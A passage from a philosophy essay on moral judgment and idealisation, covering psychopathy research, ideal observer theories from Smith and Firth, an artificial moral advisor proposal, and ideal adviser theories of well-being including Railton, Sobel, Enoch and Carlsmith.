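Fourteen psychopaths are too few to support such a broad conclusion. On four of the eleven personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths approved of it more often than the comparison groups, by 20 to 40 percentage points, but answers varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016), which combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants, points in a similar direction. Psychopathy correlated with atypical answers at .16 for dilemmas and .10 for tests of moral reasoning, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It therefore accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers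 to the dilemmas.

These results are evidence against the claim that psychopaths are blind to morality, but they are much weaker evidence that psychopaths understand it. One problem is that the question "Would you?" is about what a person would do, and people may do what they judge to be wrong. A later study, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that the difference between choice and judgment matters.

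A person may also give a correct answer by reporting other people's standards. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which some participants said whether they found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. Someone who sincerely approves of pushing a man off a bridge to save five others may be concerned for the five, or may care little about a rule against killing. For this reason, *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a study of 443 people, separately measured sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for inaction.

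The dilemmas also have no agreed answers. When psychopaths answer as other people do, their verdicts are typical but may still be mistaken. Marshall and colleagues observe that the unusual answers, which save more lives, would be more rational by some standards.

To find out what lies behind the answers, Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators gave prisoners a very fast task in which a word such as "murder" should automatically prime a negative response (*Are Psychopaths Responsible?*). It did so in prisoners low in psychopathy, but the effect was much weaker or absent in those high in psychopathy, though unpleasant things unrelated to morality affected them normally. He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them, and that when they call something wrong, they mean that others call it wrong. The results are better evidence that psychopaths lack a reaction than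 that they lack understanding. A judge who has tried murder cases for thirty years may no longer flinch at the word "murder", but she still understands why murder is wrong.

Larsen thinks that both sides have misread the evidence by assuming that psychopaths have no emotions. He notes that people who cannot process emotion at all become more or less paralysed, and psychopaths do not. He suggests that psychopaths have all the usual feelings in a weaker form, much as a short-sighted person still sees, but less clearly. Even a faint feeling of disapproval counts against an act, so a psychopath should get simple yes-or-no questions right, and sentimentalists should have predicted what Cima and colleagues found.

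Any difference should show up in how wrong psychopaths think things are. Larsen's example is a prankster who puts blue ink in someone's shampoo, which many people would call wrong without wanting a law against it. He predicts that psychopaths would leave more wrongs legal than other people would, but at the time of writing nobody had tested this directly. His account defends sentimentalism against the dilemma studies, but if psychopaths merely feel less, they cannot show what a judge who felt nothing could do.

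Psychopaths differ from other people in more than feeling. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that their practical reasoning is also impaired, so rationalists can explain their moral failings as well as sentimentalists can. May mentions a burglar who beat an old man for refusing to keep quiet, then lay down in the house to rest and slept until the police woke him. Sackris goes further and doubts that there is any specific moral faculty, or set of moral emotions, that psychopaths could have lost.

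May also finds little evidence that feelings produce moral judgments in ordinary people. In one experiment he discusses, researchers hypnotised participants to feel disgust at a certain word and then had them rate how wrong an act of bribery was. The disgusted participants gave it about 91 out of 100 and the others about 79, so both groups thought it wrong. A later analysis of 51 experiments with over 5,000 participants found a very small average effect of disgust, and none in the unpublished experiments.

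May accepts that feelings might be necessary for normal moral development. Small children cannot attend to everything or reason well yet, so they need feelings to direct their attention to what matters. This would make the acquisition claim true of human beings. But the explanation depends on the limits of a child's attention, and a learner without those limits might not need feelings. May also cites evidence that damage in adulthood to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that processes emotion, mainly affects motivation and leaves moral judgment largely intact. These patients would then no longer need the feelings they learned with, just as the deaf musician no longer needs her hearing.

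### The unfeeling predictor

Every real person feels something, so this example uses an imaginary agent that feels nothing. It can predict every moral verdict people would give, even on cases nobody has thought of yet.

This predictor would call acts cruel, lewd or courageous exactly when competent speakers would, but that need not refute McDowell. It may have found no feature common to cruel acts, and may instead work by modelling the people who judge them, as a woman can tell which jokes will make her husband laugh without any theory of what is funny. In that case the acts could be as shapeless as McDowell believes. The predictor would also have some grasp of the outlook behind the words, because it models that outlook, and his argument requires no more than that. So if the application claim is about matching human verdicts, the predictor is a counterexample to it.

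Applying a concept correctly takes more than predicting how others apply it. A person who has mastered a word can recognise mistakes in its use, whereas the predictor, like the trickster, copies them. If a whole society called its bullies courageous, the predictor would too. But feelings may not help with such errors, since the people who admired the bullies had feelings, which may have misled them.

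It is harder to say whether the predictor is a counterexample to the acquisition claim. It has acquired some concept without ever feeling anything, but a sentimentalist can say it is only the concept of what people call wrong. She can add that if nobody had ever felt pity or resentment, there would have been no verdicts to predict. That would show that a community needs feelings to have moral concepts, though perhaps not that every member does. A rationalist would say the answer depends on what the predictor does when asked whether people's verdicts are true. If it can weigh the reasons for and against them, and sometimes concludes that they are mistaken, it has the concept of wrongness whether or not it feels anything. If it can only predict how people would answer, it lacks evaluative insight, and giving it feelings would not obviously supply any.

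The significance claim is the most difficult to test. Larsen recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Jesse Prinz about Mary, who grows up alone and without moral feelings, and then shuts herself in her study with the great moral philosophers. She learns that she should maximise pleasure, or act only on principles that everyone could follow. Prinz holds that she does not truly believe that killing is wrong until the thought of doing it disturbs her. (A similar complaint about people who take moral views on trust is that they lack the emotions that fit those views.)

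Moral understanding, in the sense used so far, is a grasp of why something is right or wrong that lets a person explain it and judge new cases. If the predictor can anticipate explanations as well as verdicts, it can produce any explanation that people would accept. So either the predictor has moral understanding, or it only imitates these abilities, or moral understanding requires more than these abilities. A sentimentalist who thinks the predictor lacks understanding because it lacks feeling should explain what feeling adds.

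Shared feeling might add knowledge of what suffering is like. The predictor has never grieved, so it does not know something about the father's last weeks that seems relevant to how bad they would be. But grief is not one of the moral feelings, such as guilt and disapproval, that Prinz says Mary lacks. Someone could have grieved and still feel no disapproval of people who cause grief. We also often judge harms that we have never suffered.

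Feeling might instead give us a sense of proportion, so that torture strikes us as far worse than rudeness. But the predictor would rank the two as we do. Larsen sees the same difficulty with psychopaths. If all their moral feelings were weaker by the same degree, their comparisons could match everyone else's, and researchers might never detect the difference. Something could still be missing, but the daughter would never discover it from the friend's verdicts.

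### Knowing the good and not pursuing it

People who feel nothing can still care what they do. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing for her patient and still look after him properly because she thinks she should. A man may feel guilty all year about neglecting his mother and still not visit her. So an unfeeling friend could be thoroughly conscientious and more helpful than a tender-hearted one.

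Prinz thinks that no one could know what is good and have no motive at all to pursue it. In his view, psychopaths are unmoved because they never formed moral beliefs. Cima and colleagues think that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. May points out that rationalists can accept Cima and colleagues' view, because they can say that moral judgment moves people only insofar as they are rational.

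Hume distinguished knowing virtue from conforming the will to it to argue against moral rationalists, who held that moral truths bind every rational being, including God. He replied that they had to prove both that such truths exist and that grasping them must move every well-disposed mind, however different from ours. He thought nobody could prove the second claim without appealing to experience, and we have experience only of minds we have met. So if there are moral truths of the kind the rationalists described, a mind much better than ours at discovering them might still have no interest in acting on them.

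Such an indifferent judge could satisfy the first two premises, because the truth of a verdict does not depend on whether the judge acts on it. But the daughter has only the friend's word to go on. A friend who knew what the daughter ought to do, but did not care whether she did it, might still tell her the truth out of habit or to keep a reputation for good advice. The daughter would then be relying on that habit or concern for reputation as well as on the friend's insight.

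## Ideal observers

The daughter's friend could be wrong this time, however often the friend has been right before. Some philosophers have described an imaginary observer, impartial and fully informed, who could never be wrong. An act is right if and only if this observer would approve of it, and the observer's verdict is what makes it right. If this ideal observer theory is true, premise (2) holds trivially for the observer, but it is less clear what follows for the friend, who at best resembles such an observer.

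The best-known early version is the impartial spectator of Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). As Ben-Moshe explains in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Smith thinks we approve of someone's feelings when we imagine their situation and find that our feelings match theirs. Other people judge us likewise, and we learn to see our conduct through their eyes. But some of them do not know what happened, and some have a stake in it. We also want to deserve praise, not only receive it. A man admired for a rescue that someone else carried out may enjoy the admiration, but he knows he has not earned it. So we imagine a spectator who knows the facts and has no stake in them, and try to see our conduct "with the eyes of a third person". Smith calls this spectator conscience.

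### Firth's six conditions

Smith's spectator is a well-informed bystander. Roderick Firth required much more of his observer in his 1952 paper *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. He analyzed "this act is right" as meaning that any ideal observer would react to the act in a certain way, presumably with approval. No such observer need exist, just as a sugar lump can be soluble even if nobody puts it in water. Firth chose the observer's characteristics largely by considering why we think some people are better moral judges than others, so most of these characteristics rule out a familiar kind of mistake.

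The observer is *omniscient* about non-moral facts, so it never condemns a driver out of ignorance that his brakes failed. Firth leaves out moral facts because an observer who already knew which acts were right would only be reporting that knowledge, which would make the definition circular.

Firth thought it would be circular to say that the observer needs only the relevant facts, because a relevant fact is just one that would make a difference to an ideal observer. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, discusses a way around this that Firth credited to his critic Richard Brandt. We imagine an observer with no beliefs, add true beliefs one at a time, and count a fact as relevant if it changes the observer's reaction. Firth replied that the result depends on what the observer already believes. An observer who does not know that a man is engaged will not react differently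 on learning that he has married someone else. Campbell proposes testing the facts in every possible order and counting a fact as relevant if it ever makes a difference. No human could carry out this test, but it would define relevance without circularity.

The observer is also *omnipercipient*, meaning it can picture all the facts at once, as vividly as if it were perceiving them. A man may know that a famine has killed forty thousand people but be more upset about his neighbour's dog because he can picture it more vividly. Firth thought we fail to treat strangers like brothers largely because we cannot imagine their joys and sorrows as vividly. Campbell doubts imagination is enough, because a vindictive observer could use it to work out how to hurt people.

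A *disinterested* observer does not favour any person or thing merely because it is that particular one. A mother fails this condition if she thinks her son deserves the prize and would have thought the same of any other boy had he been hers.

The observer is *dispassionate*, so anger at a man over one thing cannot lead it to find fault with everything he does. Firth left out even love and compassion. He accepted that they may make someone a better person, but thought they help a judge only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to go with them, which the observer already has.

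It is *consistent*, unlike a magistrate who gives harsher sentences before lunch than after it.

Finally, the observer is *otherwise normal*, like an average human being in all other respects. This excludes someone calm and well informed who likes the sound of crying. It also gives the observer ordinary human reactions, since a mind with only the other five characteristics might not react to anything.

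### Whether ideal observers would agree

Brandt doubted that everyone who met these conditions would react the same way. Suppose two ideal observers consider whether the daughter should tell her father that his son is not coming. Both know exactly how he would take the news, and neither has anything to gain. But one grew up among people who think it contemptuous to keep the truth from the dying, and the other among people who think it an ordinary kindness. The first disapproves of silence and the second approves, yet neither has made a mistake that Firth's conditions would remove.

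Because Firth's definition refers to *any* ideal observer, an act is right only if all of them would approve of it, and wrong only if all of them would disapprove. If they are divided, the act is neither, so if they were divided about every act, nothing would be right or wrong.

A defender of Firth could reply that one of the two must still be biased towards the customs of the people who raised them. That may be true, but it is hard to say how an observer with no upbringing would react, or in what sense it would be normal. The defender also needs independent evidence of bias, because otherwise "ideal" would just mean "in agreement with the other ideal observers".

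Brandt preferred a relativist version of the theory, in which an act could be right relative to some observers and wrong relative to others. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory by arguing that it can account for genuine moral disagreement. If the daughter thinks silence is wrong and her friend thinks it is right, then on Firth's theory they are making incompatible claims about the same observers. On Brandt's version they might be talking about different observers, in which case both could be correct and they would not genuinely disagree.

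Ben-Moshe also discusses an intermediate view, taken from the philosopher Thomas Carson. If ideal observers would agree about some moral questions and not others, only some moral questions have objectively correct answers. Ben-Moshe thinks Smith's theory allows for this view. Smith remarks that manners Russians would think highly polite would seem barbarous at the French court. On Ben-Moshe's reading, each society can form its own impartial spectator, but a universal spectator, who takes everyone's interests into account, limits what the local ones may approve of. The universal spectator rules out slavery and genocide but lets standards of politeness vary between societies. It is not obvious whether the universal spectator would settle the daughter's question or leave it to the local ones.

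### What attachment lets people see

Someone with no attachments might also miss things that matter. Margaret Urban Walker complains that her fellow philosophers seldom picture a person making a moral decision as a close friend, a loving parent or a perceptive adviser, although such people are especially good at finding out what a situation is like for those in it.

In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Kawall (2006) replies that the theory is about what makes acts right, and does not require anyone to imitate the observer when deciding what to do. An omniscient observer already knows whatever a loving parent could discover, though the rest of us may have to love someone to discover it. An impartial observer can also approve of partiality. If a father runs into a burning house to save his child, the observer might approve of him all the more for not stopping to wonder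 what an ideal observer would think.

This is a good reply if attachment only provides information. But attachment may also make some facts stand out. When a car passes, the daughter sees her father glance at the door. The observer sees this too, but sees the pattern on the curtains just as vividly. Walker asks how we should imagine what would be salient to God, who sees everything. Kawall answers that we have no reason to think an observer judging a white lie would care about the weather on a distant planet, since compassionate and honest people do not.

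That answer works best for an observer who is compassionate and honest, and Kawall proposes one in *Virtue Theory and Ideal Observers*. He holds that an act is right if an unimpaired, fully informed and virtuous observer would deem it right. Compassion would give the observer a reason to attend to the glance and not the curtains. But the theory would be circular if it described virtuous people as those who tend to do what is right, so it needs another account of virtue. Campbell adds only benevolence, by which he means impartial care for the welfare of all conscious creatures. This avoids the circle, but it makes welfare the only thing of essential moral value. Anyone who thinks the father has a claim to the truth, even if it does him no good, will therefore reject Campbell's choice of observer.

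### What counts as normal

If humans had evolved to enjoy watching strangers suffer, a normal observer might approve of public torture, and the theory seems to imply that torture would have been right. Disinterest would not prevent this, because someone can enjoy watching suffering without caring who suffers. Dispassion might prevent it by excluding the enjoyment, but if it excludes every feeling of that kind, it is hard to see how the observer could approve of anything.

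One reply is that "normal" refers to human beings as they actually are. For Campbell, the connection between moral value and an observer's reactions is like the one between water and H2O, which had to be discovered. If rivers had been full of some other liquid, that liquid would not have been water. Similarly, if everyone had enjoyed torture, it would still have been wrong, because people like us would disapprove of it. This yields the right verdict on the torturers, but they could use the same argument to condemn us, and the reply does not explain why our psychology should set the standard for them.

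Campbell's own observer has the simplest psychology that would allow it to be informed, rational and benevolent, and it does not have to be normal. Its benevolence then plays most of the role that human nature played in Firth's theory, and Campbell has to defend benevolence on other grounds.

Some of Smith's readers also worry that the impartial spectator only has the normal reactions of a particular society. Ben-Moshe replies that people can move from their own society's spectator to the universal one by learning more and sympathising more widely. Even slaveholders think that whoever settles a dispute between two of them should be impartial, but they are wrong about who counts. John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist, used what he had seen to correct that error. He had often slept in African towns in a house full of trade goods, with only a mat for a door, and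 he contradicted people who called the inhabitants savages. His case shows how a person could overcome the prejudices of their society, though other captains saw much the same things and went on trading.

Firth cannot easily answer Brandt by defining "normal" more narrowly. A narrower definition would make ideal observers more likely to agree, but it would also make right and wrong depend more on whichever psychology the definition picks out.

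### Coming closer to the ideal

No real person is an ideal observer, and it may seem that we could never know what one would approve of. Kawall thinks that we often can. We can predict how a bat will react without having its powers of echolocation, and in the same way we can predict an ideal observer's reactions without sharing its point of view. He suggests that we learn from moral exemplars such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. Day knew a great deal about poverty and had an admirable character, so her approval of a project is good but fallible evidence that an ideal observer would approve of it too. (Ben-Moshe is sceptical of some of Kawall's solutions, and thinks that Firth's observer is too remote from human beings for its decisions to bind or motivate us.)

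The friend's verdict could be evidence of the same kind. If the friend knows more than the daughter about how dying people take bad news, and is otherwise at least as good a judge, the friend's verdict is probably closer than hers to the ideal observer's. But people who are better judges in one respect are often worse in another.

Suppose that two brothers inherit a farm, and that an ideal observer would approve of dividing its value equally, with an adjustment for what each brother contributed. The elder did unpaid work worth £30,000. The younger lent their mother £40,000 and never asked for it back, so he should get £10,000 more than the elder. A stranger who knows none of this recommends equal shares, which is off by £10,000. The family's accountant knows all of it, but he is the elder brother's godfather. He tells himself that the loan was partly a way of gaining influence, and counts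 only half of it. He recommends that the elder get £10,000 more, which is off by £20,000, so his advice is worse than the stranger's even though he knows far more.

More information can mislead even an impartial judge. If the stranger learned about the unpaid work but not the loan, he would recommend £30,000 more for the elder brother. That is £40,000 too much, a larger error than he made when he knew about neither. The brothers would do best to get the facts from the accountant and let the stranger weigh them.

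The daughter is in some ways like the accountant. She knows her father much better than her friend does, but she dreads the conversation and may be mistaking her own relief for his peace of mind. The friend is calmer and has less at stake, but may not know how often the father asks about his son. Neither is clearly closer to an ideal observer.

### An adviser that uses the user's principles

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose software that would perform some of an ideal observer's functions. It would help with everyday choices. For example, someone who wants to protect the environment may not know which bin to put a cup in, and someone who cares about animals may choose a restaurant because its sign looks wholesome. The software would gather the facts, apply the user's principles, and recommend the option that best satisfies them, perhaps with a ranking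 of the others. If users could not state their principles, the software could infer them from answers to questions about cases.

This advisor would be dispassionate and consistent, like Firth's observer. It would also be disinterested, unless the user told it to favour someone. It would not be omniscient, because it has to select the relevant facts, which it would do using the user's values. It would not be a normal human being either, although Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that a person and an advisor together could count as normal.

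They conclude that the advisor would meet the requirements of ideal observer theory, but this seems too strong. By their own account, its recommendation of an act means only that *if* these are the user's principles, the user ought to do it. It might advise the daughter to tell her father if she told it that honesty matters most, but advise silence on the same facts if her friend told it that peace of mind matters most. Two advisors that disagreed in this way would both be working properly, whereas the disagreement Brandt describes between ideal observers is a problem for Firth.

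The advisor could therefore have considerable theoretical authority on the facts and on what the user's principles imply, much like the priest in Howell's example who works out what someone's own values require. But it would have no authority on whether those principles are correct, so it would give an egoist excellent advice by egoist standards even if egoism is mistaken.

Giubilini and Savulescu would limit the advice with "moral filters", basic constraints that a group of moral experts might choose, such as a ban on advice about killing or stealing. They defend the filters on practical grounds, as we might defend the laws of a liberal society, without relying on any view about moral truth. The filters would block some bad advice, but any advice that passed them would still be only as good as the user's principles.

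They themselves reject relativism, and see the advisor as a first step away from it. The advisor could show users the full consequences of their principles and suggest other principles. A later version might describe what admirable people had done in similar situations, and perhaps try to persuade the user. Its advice could be evidence of what an ideal observer would approve of, as Dorothy Day's example is, if its programmers had chosen the right people to admire.

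## Ideal advisers

The software that Giubilini and Savulescu describe would accept its user's principles as given. Ideal adviser theories, which are about well-being rather than right and wrong, also start from one particular person, but according to them, what is good for her is what she would want for herself if she knew all the relevant facts. Each person has her own adviser, who, unlike Firth's observer, need not be impartial.

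The idea of an ideal adviser starts from the observation that people often want what does them no good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, though the two are incompatible and the marriage would fail. People can also fail to want something they would love, such as pineapple, because they have never tried it. John Stuart Mill therefore relied on the preferences of people who were fully acquainted with both things they were comparing. Later in the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick connected a person's good with what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like.

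### From the informed self to the adviser

The simplest theory of this kind is that something is good for a person if she would want it were she fully informed. This goes wrong whenever information changes what a person needs. A newcomer to a city would benefit from a map. If she were fully informed, she would know every street and would not want one, so the theory implies that a map would do her no good. The case of a dying father whose son has refused to come is more serious. A fully informed version of the father already knows about the refusal, so he has no wish to be told. But this doesn't show whether the actual father, who doesn't know, would be better off hearing it.

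Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. Someone commits it by defining a feature of a thing in terms of what would happen under certain conditions, when those conditions would change the feature. According to the 2007 blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, Peter Railton designed his theory to avoid the fallacy.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving an ordinary person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances. He calls this improved person A+. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual situation, rather than what A+ wants for himself. A+ already has all the information, but he may well want A to have more. In the same way, the informed father could want his actual self to hear the news or to be spared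 it.

Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels wretched. He craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar and he hopes it will settle his stomach. He is homesick but also dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows how much Lonnie would dislike drinking clear liquids, and what would happen if he went without them. He would therefore want Lonnie to want the clear liquids. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but wants clear liquids from the start. He drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Both men acted on their wants, and Railton explains that Tad did better because his wants better matched his interests.

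Something is good for a person, then, if it would satisfy an interest of this sort. Railton sums this up as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing". A+ may find several alternatives equally appealing, and then no single one is best for A. A+ may also want things for A that other people find repulsive. Railton accepts this, since some people may need unappetising things to flourish, and he would rather criticise such things as immoral or philistine than deny that they could be good for anyone.

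Railton thinks his theory also explains why people care what their advisers would want. If someone became vividly convinced that, with full knowledge, she would want her actual self not to want something, she would presumably feel that this counted against pursuing it, even if she still desired it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that an adviser cannot reasonably want a person to have a desire that the person has no rational way of acquiring, so what the adviser can recommend depends partly on what he could reliably convey to that person. Lonnie could come to want clear liquids if somebody explained dehydration to him, but an adviser might know things that nobody could get across.

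Railton thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. He compares an ideally informed person who judges that a sample of uranium has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The chance explains the judgment, not the reverse. So the verdict of Lonnie-Plus is evidence of what is good for Lonnie. But Railton identifies the relevant facts as the ones Lonnie-Plus would draw on, so the adviser still helps to define what is good for Lonnie. Others, including the subjectivists about well-being whom Sobel defends, treat the verdict as constitutive of what is good for a person.

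Fumagalli (2025) notes in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that even leading critics accept that it was an improvement to ask what a person's informed self would want for their actual self. The critics' main objections concern the informed self who acts as adviser.

### What full information would do to a person

Lonnie-Plus needs to know about milk, dehydration and Lonnie, but an adviser on how a whole life should go would need to know what each possible life would be like to live. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single point of view could contain all of this. In one of his examples, an adviser would have to experience every possible first kiss to forecast them all perfectly. But after one kiss, she could not find out what the others would have been like as first kisses.

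The same difficulty arises whenever ignorance is part of what a life is like. The father's contented waiting depends on his not knowing that his son has refused. The adviser does know, so he has to compare hope with grief when he can feel only the grief. A defender of the theory could let the adviser live each life in turn with no memory of the others. But the adviser would have to remember them all to compare them, and the memory of a hopeful wait may feel very different to someone who knows how it ended.

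Perhaps an adviser does not need first-hand experience of everything. A mother of three can no longer experience being childless, but she can remember fairly well what it was like. Sobel points out that David Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination, not knowledge of every truth, and that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs. Despite his objection, Sobel thinks that theories based on informed desires are the most plausible available. However, if the adviser needs only a good forecast of what a life would be like, there may be several good forecasts of the same life, and his wishes might depend on which one he has.

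Connie Rosati worries that having as much information as an ideal adviser needs would turn the adviser into a stranger. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To know fully what this is like for them, her adviser must empathise with them. The woman lacks empathy, so what this more sensitive person wants may not move her. She is like someone who hates chocolate and learns that a chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order a chocolate pie. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and the adviser's wishes may not do so.

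The pie example does not fit Railton's theory well. An adviser who knew that the actual woman hated chocolate would hardly want her to eat the pie, however much the adviser loved it. The case of the tactless woman is harder. The adviser might want her to be gentler because she would otherwise lose her friends and miss them, a reason based on something she cares about. Or the adviser might want this only because the friends' embarrassment is painful to think about, a reason that has little to do with her good. Full information does not guarantee that all the adviser's wishes for her would rest on reasons of the first kind.

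Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Choosing an ice cream flavour leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding which sensibilities to cultivate and which to suppress. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who appreciated both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that this adviser is difficult to imagine, and that her arguments apply only to theories that require the adviser to know everything. Rosati might accept an adviser who knew everything the actual woman was capable of knowing.

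Other replies question what Rosati assumes about the person who gets the advice. She objects that the theory identifies people with their present motives, and so cannot properly help someone who is asking what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that we can count a person's ideals among her motives. Sarch (2010) rejects the more basic claim that nothing can be good in itself for someone unless she is capable of caring about it. He examines five arguments Rosati gives for this claim and thinks none succeeds. If he is right, the adviser's wishes for the tactless woman could be correct even if she did not care about them. But then it is less clear why her good should depend on anybody's wishes, since much of the theory's appeal came from connecting her good with what she herself cares about.

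Even an adviser who remained recognisably the same person would have to take in the facts in some form. Richard Brandt, who had criticised Firth's ideal observer, proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive vivid exposure to all the relevant information. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that the form in which the information is presented affects the result. A man deciding whether to give up veal could study a table of calf-pen sizes, watch a film about one calf, or spend an afternoon in the shed. All three could inform him accurately, but he might stop wanting veal after the afternoon in the shed and not after studying the table. Requiring the most vivid presentation would favour whatever is easiest to picture, such as the calf's face rather than the farmer's debts.

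The adviser could perhaps take in the facts in every form, but he would do so in some order, and the order might matter too. Railton offers two reasons to hope that there would still be a definite result. First, we often know how a small change in belief would affect someone's desires. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A long series of such changes might lead to Lonnie-Plus, if their order made no difference in the end, which Railton admits is a big "if". Second, people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do, so specifying everything the adviser believes might largely determine what he wants.

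### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's 2005 article *Why Idealize?* contains an objection that would apply even to an adviser with none of these problems. In his comparison, which Sobel quotes, someone who wants to know the time has good reason to make sure his watch battery is charged, because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, no reading could be wrong, and he would not have that reason to improve the watch. Likewise, it makes sense to give the adviser more information if there are already facts about what is good for Lonnie and the adviser is a way of finding them. But if the adviser's wishes make things good for Lonnie, we need some other reason to consult Lonnie-Plus instead of Lonnie.

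One reason for idealising might be that Lonnie's actual wants give the wrong answers. Enoch thinks a theory needs more in its favour than giving the answers we already accept. People who are unsure what is good for them do try to imagine their options more fully, but he thinks they do this because they believe, at least implicitly, that there is an independent truth to find. He concedes that a philosopher could still defend idealising as part of a new understanding of value meant to replace our present one. Sobel points out that several prominent defenders of idealising had offered their theories in this way.

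Sobel's main reply is that idealising does track independent facts, but these are ordinary facts about what the options are like. He describes a careful test of which flavour of ice cream a taster likes best. The experimenters might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste does not always spoil the same one. They do not need to know in advance which flavour ought to win, because they are only making sure that she reacts to the ice cream as it really is. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart, by contrast, wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Informed desires are, in a sense, more genuinely for their objects, and Sobel thinks subjectivists can favour them for that reason without assuming that anything is good independently of desire.

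Enoch also argues that subjectivists should favour actual desires by default, because they want a person's good to be connected to her as she is. Sobel answers that something can suit a person before she wants it. Travellers ask local people which restaurants are good, and it would be strange for a traveller to refuse to ask because the answer would give her desires that seem alien to her now.

This is a good answer as far as information is concerned, though Enoch later published a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The answer does less to justify the other improvements philosophers make to the adviser, because the need to know what the options are like does not explain why an adviser should be calm or consistent, or should lack the desires that the actual person is ashamed of.

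### Advisers who disagree

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains his doubts about a view he had been inclined to accept, that what people should value depends on what idealised versions of them would value. Some of the mistakes he wanted the theory to correct are plainly factual. For example, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Harriet, by contrast, feels a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail, and wishes she did not. If we decide that the idealised Harriet would lack this desire, we are siding with one of her desires against another, and no fact about the colleague requires us to do that.

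In another of Carlsmith's examples, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If his adviser has read the novel, the adviser is an egoist who thinks it opened his eyes, but an adviser who hasn't read it may still be an altruist who thinks it brainwashes people. Full information seems to require reading the novel, but it also requires reading everything else, and Carlsmith suspects that the order of reading could matter here too.

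A far more powerful adviser would be even harder to assess. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It recommends filling the world with intricate patterns of light that compute something he has no concept of, and warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he were transformed in the same way. He cannot tell whether this adviser has seen something precious or gone badly wrong, and he wonders whether there is an answer.

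Someone has to decide which procedures count as idealising. Carlsmith doubts that the facts alone could settle this, since they don't determine how to weigh simple principles against intuitions, or why what a person wants when calm should count for more than what she wants when emotional. If we use her actual attitudes to choose the procedure, we treat those attitudes as infallible, and she may be as torn about procedures as about everything else. If we use her idealised attitudes, the account is circular, because we need a procedure to idealise them. Nor is it enough that people who have gone through a procedure approve of it, since successful brainwashing could also produce that approval.

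Carlsmith concludes that choosing among idealising procedures is an exercise of one's values, and partly a choice about who to be. A man he knows was distressed to think that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the man is free to reject that self, since what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to. He can still consult his idealised selves, and trust some of them a great deal, but he has to decide which ones to trust.

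Carlsmith allows, however, that different idealisation procedures might lead to much the same place, and that even if they diverged, they could still agree on many questions. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to devote his resources to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him almost regardless of which version he consulted. One reader of the essay suggested idealising in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next, and Carlsmith thought it reasonable to trust the result over our present selves. The first steps might be as ordinary as getting some sleep and hearing the other side of a quarrel. The suggestion helps less with the later steps, where the reader agreed that hard questions about which idealisations are best would return.

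Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, proposed extending the idea to humanity as a whole. His "coherent extrapolated volition" is, roughly, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish to be. A powerful AI would work this out and act on it where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. The difficulties with one person's adviser then arise for everyone, and different people might also reach different but equally coherent views. But Yudkowsky's proposal is a way of finding out what to do, so it can leave some questions open, whereas a definition of a person's good should apply to every case.

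### Settling for informed preferences

Since perfect advisers raise so many problems, an imperfect one might serve better. Fumagalli distinguishes three theories on which people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. The first counts the preferences people actually have, the second counts the informed preferences they are able to form with accurate information and considered judgment, and the third counts the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities. He thinks the ideal version is untenable and defends the informed one. He also thinks that how much a person must know can vary with the person and the choice.

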